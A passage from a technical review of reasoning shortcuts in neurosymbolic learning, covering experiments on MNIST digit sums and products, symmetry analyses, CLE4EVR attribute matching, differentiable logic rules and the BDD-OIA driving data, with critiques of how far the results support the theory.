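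The experiment does not test the predicted difference in rates between sums and products, because such a test would have to vary the number of pairs. Both rules reached about the same accuracy with 2,000 pairs. Upreti and Belle describe the results as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it.

Products did cause difficulties in other experiments. When Upreti and Belle added two more terms to the loss, classifiers trained on products tended to drift towards reading digits as 0. They also had the model choose the rule from a list of candidates. With an untrained classifier, it chose correctly in every run for sums and in 95% of runs for exclusive-or, but in only 20% for products. With a trained classifier, it always chose correctly, although that classifier had already been trained under the correct rule. Choosing the right rule does not show that the digits are right, since a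 classifier that swaps the digits fits exclusive-or just as well as a correct one.

Label noise had the opposite effect. After Upreti and Belle corrupted 70% of the training labels, the predicted digits gave the right label for 83% of test pairs under multiplication, but only 12% under addition or exclusive-or. The theorems assume clean labels and do not predict this difference. Upreti and Belle suggest it arises because 19 of the 100 digit pairs have the product 0.

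### Misread digits beside a zero

A network that has learned the intended digits still occasionally misreads an image, and sometimes the label it predicts is correct anyway. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu examines where this happens. He trained classifiers on sums and on products with the semantic loss, using ten random seeds for each task. Each run used 6,000 random pairs from a pool of 15,000 MNIST images. The test set contained 2,000 other pairs, 20 for each of the 100 combinations of digits. Xu then repeated the experiment with a separate classifier for each position in the pair.

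| Classifier | Task | Both digits right | Wrong digits, right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Sum | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Shared | Product | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Separate | Sum | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Separate | Product | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

Each row combines ten runs on the same 2,000 pairs. Neither task has a shortcut under the counting formula, whether the classifiers are shared or separate, and the networks did learn the intended digits. Xu calls the cases in the fourth column shortcuts, but they are isolated misreadings. For example, a network that reads almost every 3 correctly may mistake one unusual 3 for a 5.

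All 94 cases with the shared classifier occurred at the product 0. Xu compares this with a classification of the labels by symmetry. In the two tasks, 49 labels fit more than one digit pair. Renaming the values separately in each position connects all the pairs for each of these labels except the product 0. If both positions must use the same renaming, it also fails to connect all the pairs for 12 other labels, the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36, because it cannot turn two equal digits into two different ones. None of the 94 cases occurred at these 12 labels.

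Symmetry is not needed to explain the exact match. A single misread digit changes any sum, and it changes a product unless the other digit is 0. For every label except a product of 0, the classifiers can therefore misread digits and still get the label right only if two errors cancel. They misread about 1.6% of digits in the sum task, so only about 5 of the 20,000 evaluations should contain two misread digits, and few of those errors would cancel. Symmetry also did not guarantee that the 48 labels would be free of such cases, as Xu acknowledges. The only case among the sums occurred at one of those labels, when separate classifiers read a 2 and a 7 as 7 and 2.

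Xu also changed the rule so that 7 took over the role of 0. The new rule adds 3 to each digit, keeps only the last digit of the result, multiplies the two numbers and renames the products. A 7 becomes 0 before the multiplication, so any pair with a 7 has the product 0, which is renamed 7. In models retrained with ten seeds, all 33 cases of wrong digits with the right label occurred at the label 7. Where these errors occur therefore depends on the rule and not on how a handwritten 0 looks.

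### Ordinary confusion or an effect of training

The 94 cases amount to 9.4 per run. To find out how many would result from ordinary digit confusion, Xu recorded how often each trained network mistook each digit for each of the others. He then simulated errors at these rates on the same test pairs, independently for the two positions. The simulation produced 6.2 cases per run, and the product was 0 in 99.9% of them.

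A rough calculation gives the same figure. The classifiers trained on products misread about 1.5% of digits. The test set has 360 pairs with exactly one 0, where misreading the other digit leaves the product at 0, and 20 pairs of two 0s, where misreading either digit leaves it at 0. The expected number of such misreadings is (360 + 2 × 20) × 0.015 = 6.

The observed rate exceeded the simulated one in all ten runs, by 3.2 cases on average. Xu attributes the excess to training, though he calls this an interpretation. He argues that if the network gives the first image a probability of 0.99 of being a 0, the product has a probability of at least 0.99 of being 0, whatever the second image shows. The loss on such a pair therefore depends very little on how the network reads the second digit, so training hardly corrects a misreading there.

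However, weak correction in training cannot explain why the classifier misreads digits beside a 0 more often in the test set. It could make a class of digits harder to read everywhere, but the classifier reads each image on its own, so a neighbouring 0 cannot affect how it reads a digit. The extra errors must come from the particular images that appear beside a 0 in the test set.

All ten runs used the same test pairs, so a few unusually hard images would produce an excess in every run. If hard images fall beside a 0 independently at random, and the expected number that do is 6.2, then nine or more will do so about 17% of the time. Xu computed the confidence interval for the excess, 2.3 to 4.2, by resampling the runs but not the images, so it does not reflect this source of chance.

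Xu's other results fit this explanation. Separate classifiers, tested on the same pairs, produced 10.1 cases per run. When 7 took over the role of 0, different images appeared beside the decisive digit, and the number fell to 3.3 per run. Two attempts to correct the supposed effect of training also failed. Adding a penalty on uncertain readings beside a 0 resulted in 95 cases, compared with 93 without it. Labelling the digits in a quarter of the pairs with product 0 resulted in 101, compared with 94. Repeating the evaluation with newly drawn test pairs would show whether any excess remains.

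### Matching attributes without learning their names

Xu's last experiment uses the rule from CLE4EVR, where the label is positive if two objects match in colour, shape and material. Xu replaced the images with synthetic inputs, each made by adding noise to a fixed random vector for an attribute value. He trained networks on the label alone and tested each of ten runs on 1,500 scenes in which the objects match.

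Wrong concepts are common in this task. With one classifier per attribute shared by both objects, the networks predicted a matching but wrong combination in 10,154 of 15,000 evaluations (68%). With a separate classifier for every attribute of each object, they did so in 10,069 (67%). Much of this follows from the rule, because swapping the names "red" and "blue" for every object changes no label. Even a network that sorted all the values perfectly but named them at random would get all three attributes right in only one scene in twelve on average. Xu deliberately made the inputs noisy so that errors would be frequent, and the published totals do not separate renamed values from values misread because of noise.

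Xu also reports that a symmetry connects the true and predicted combinations in all 20,223 of these errors. This was guaranteed because symmetries connect all 12 matching combinations. As he notes, the result is a check on his calculations.

### Rules that name the concepts

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) study how the way rules are connected to the network affects shortcuts. They write the rules as a matrix in which each row is a rule and each column is a statement or its negation, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". The network gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. Matrix operations then compute how strongly these values violate each rule, and training reduces the violations.

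In MNIST-Half, one of their test tasks, two wrong mappings fit the four training sums. One maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3. DeepProbLog cannot detect this mapping because, when the 2 and the 3 are read as 3 and 2, it gives the sum 5 a probability of 1 and has a loss of 0. In the matrix version that Takemura and Inoue give as an example, the same reading violates a rule completely and receives a very large loss.

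However, the two versions contain different knowledge. The usual rule requires the digits of a pair labelled 5 to add up to 5, while the rule in the matrix requires them to be a 2 followed by a 3. Each of the four labels then allows only one of the 25 concept vectors, so the knowledge complexity is 24, the threshold at which the impossibility theorem no longer applies. The labels have in effect become concept annotations, and any method given these rules could rule out both wrong mappings.

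Takemura and Inoue report that their method significantly reduces shortcuts compared with earlier methods. They attribute this to the one-to-one link between the network's outputs and the statements in the rules. Separating the effect of this link from that of more specific rules would require a comparison in which every system uses the same rules.

In the other main task, a network can satisfy a rule without using the concept the rule is meant to teach. The training data contain no labels for the digit 6, so the network has to learn it from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a turned image as a 9, and then it learns nothing about 6s.

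The arithmetic operation that replaces "and" affects how strongly training favours satisfying the rule by denying its premise. Let p be the truth value of "the turned image is a 9" and q that of "the image is a 6". With the product operator, the violation is p(1 − q). If p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, lowering p by 0.01 reduces the violation by 0.009, while raising q by 0.01 reduces it by only 0.003. The training signal to deny the 9 is therefore three times as strong as the signal to recognise the 6.

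The matrix method uses the Łukasiewicz operator, for which the violation is p − q if p is larger than q, and 0 otherwise. Both changes now reduce the violation by 0.01, so the preference disappears. But when p and q are both 0.1, the violation is already 0, so the rule has no further effect even though the network does not recognise 6s. The operator therefore changes how training proceeds, but the network can still learn the shortcut.

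### How far the experiments support the theory

The best-supported prediction is that a network learns the intended concepts if no shortcut exists and training succeeds. Xu's results for sums and products agree with those of Upreti and Belle, and with He and Li's experiments on pairs of divisors with a unique solution. The second condition matters. In the weighted-sum experiment, for example, some systems misread most digits without pretraining, although the data allowed no consistent misreading.

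When shortcuts exist, the theory predicts less. The symmetry argument gives the odds for bitwise exclusive-or, but most shortcuts do not come from a renaming that leaves every label probability unchanged. The sums from 16 digit pairs are an example. Of the 36 readings that fit, one sixth read the even digits correctly and one sixth read the odd digits correctly, so picking one at random would give an average digit accuracy of about 17%. Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured a much lower concept score for DeepProbLog, 4%, and counting the readings does not explain why training favours the wrong ones.

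The evidence also comes from a narrow range of tasks. Handwritten digits are easy to sort into ten groups, which is close to what He and Li assume in their theorem. Several groups have independently obtained similar results for sums. The results for bitwise exclusive-or come from 20 runs by one group, and the results on errors beside a 0 come from a single-author preprint that used one test set.

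### Driving data

Most of the evidence on real photographs comes from BDD-OIA. This evidence is much weaker because the networks trained by He and Li and by Bortolotti and colleagues were far from fitting the dataset's labels.

The symmetry argument still gives a limit, because it holds whether or not training succeeds. In the simple driving task, swapping the pedestrian and red-light outputs leaves the probability of every action unchanged. If both outputs start with random weights and the network trains on actions alone, it is as likely to learn the swapped names as the correct ones, so its chance of learning the correct ones is at most one half.

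Under BDD-OIA's rules, the road is clear when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle. If the rules use these four concepts only here, all 24 ways of assigning their names are equally likely, and a network trained only on actions has at most a 1 in 24 chance of naming all four correctly. More video of the same kind would not improve this chance.

Concept annotations help distinguish the intended concepts from shortcuts that fit the labels equally well, but they have not eliminated shortcuts in practice. Even with prototypes, DeepProbLog's concept score on BDD-OIA stayed low. The overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues reports no strategy that removes all shortcuts on driving data.
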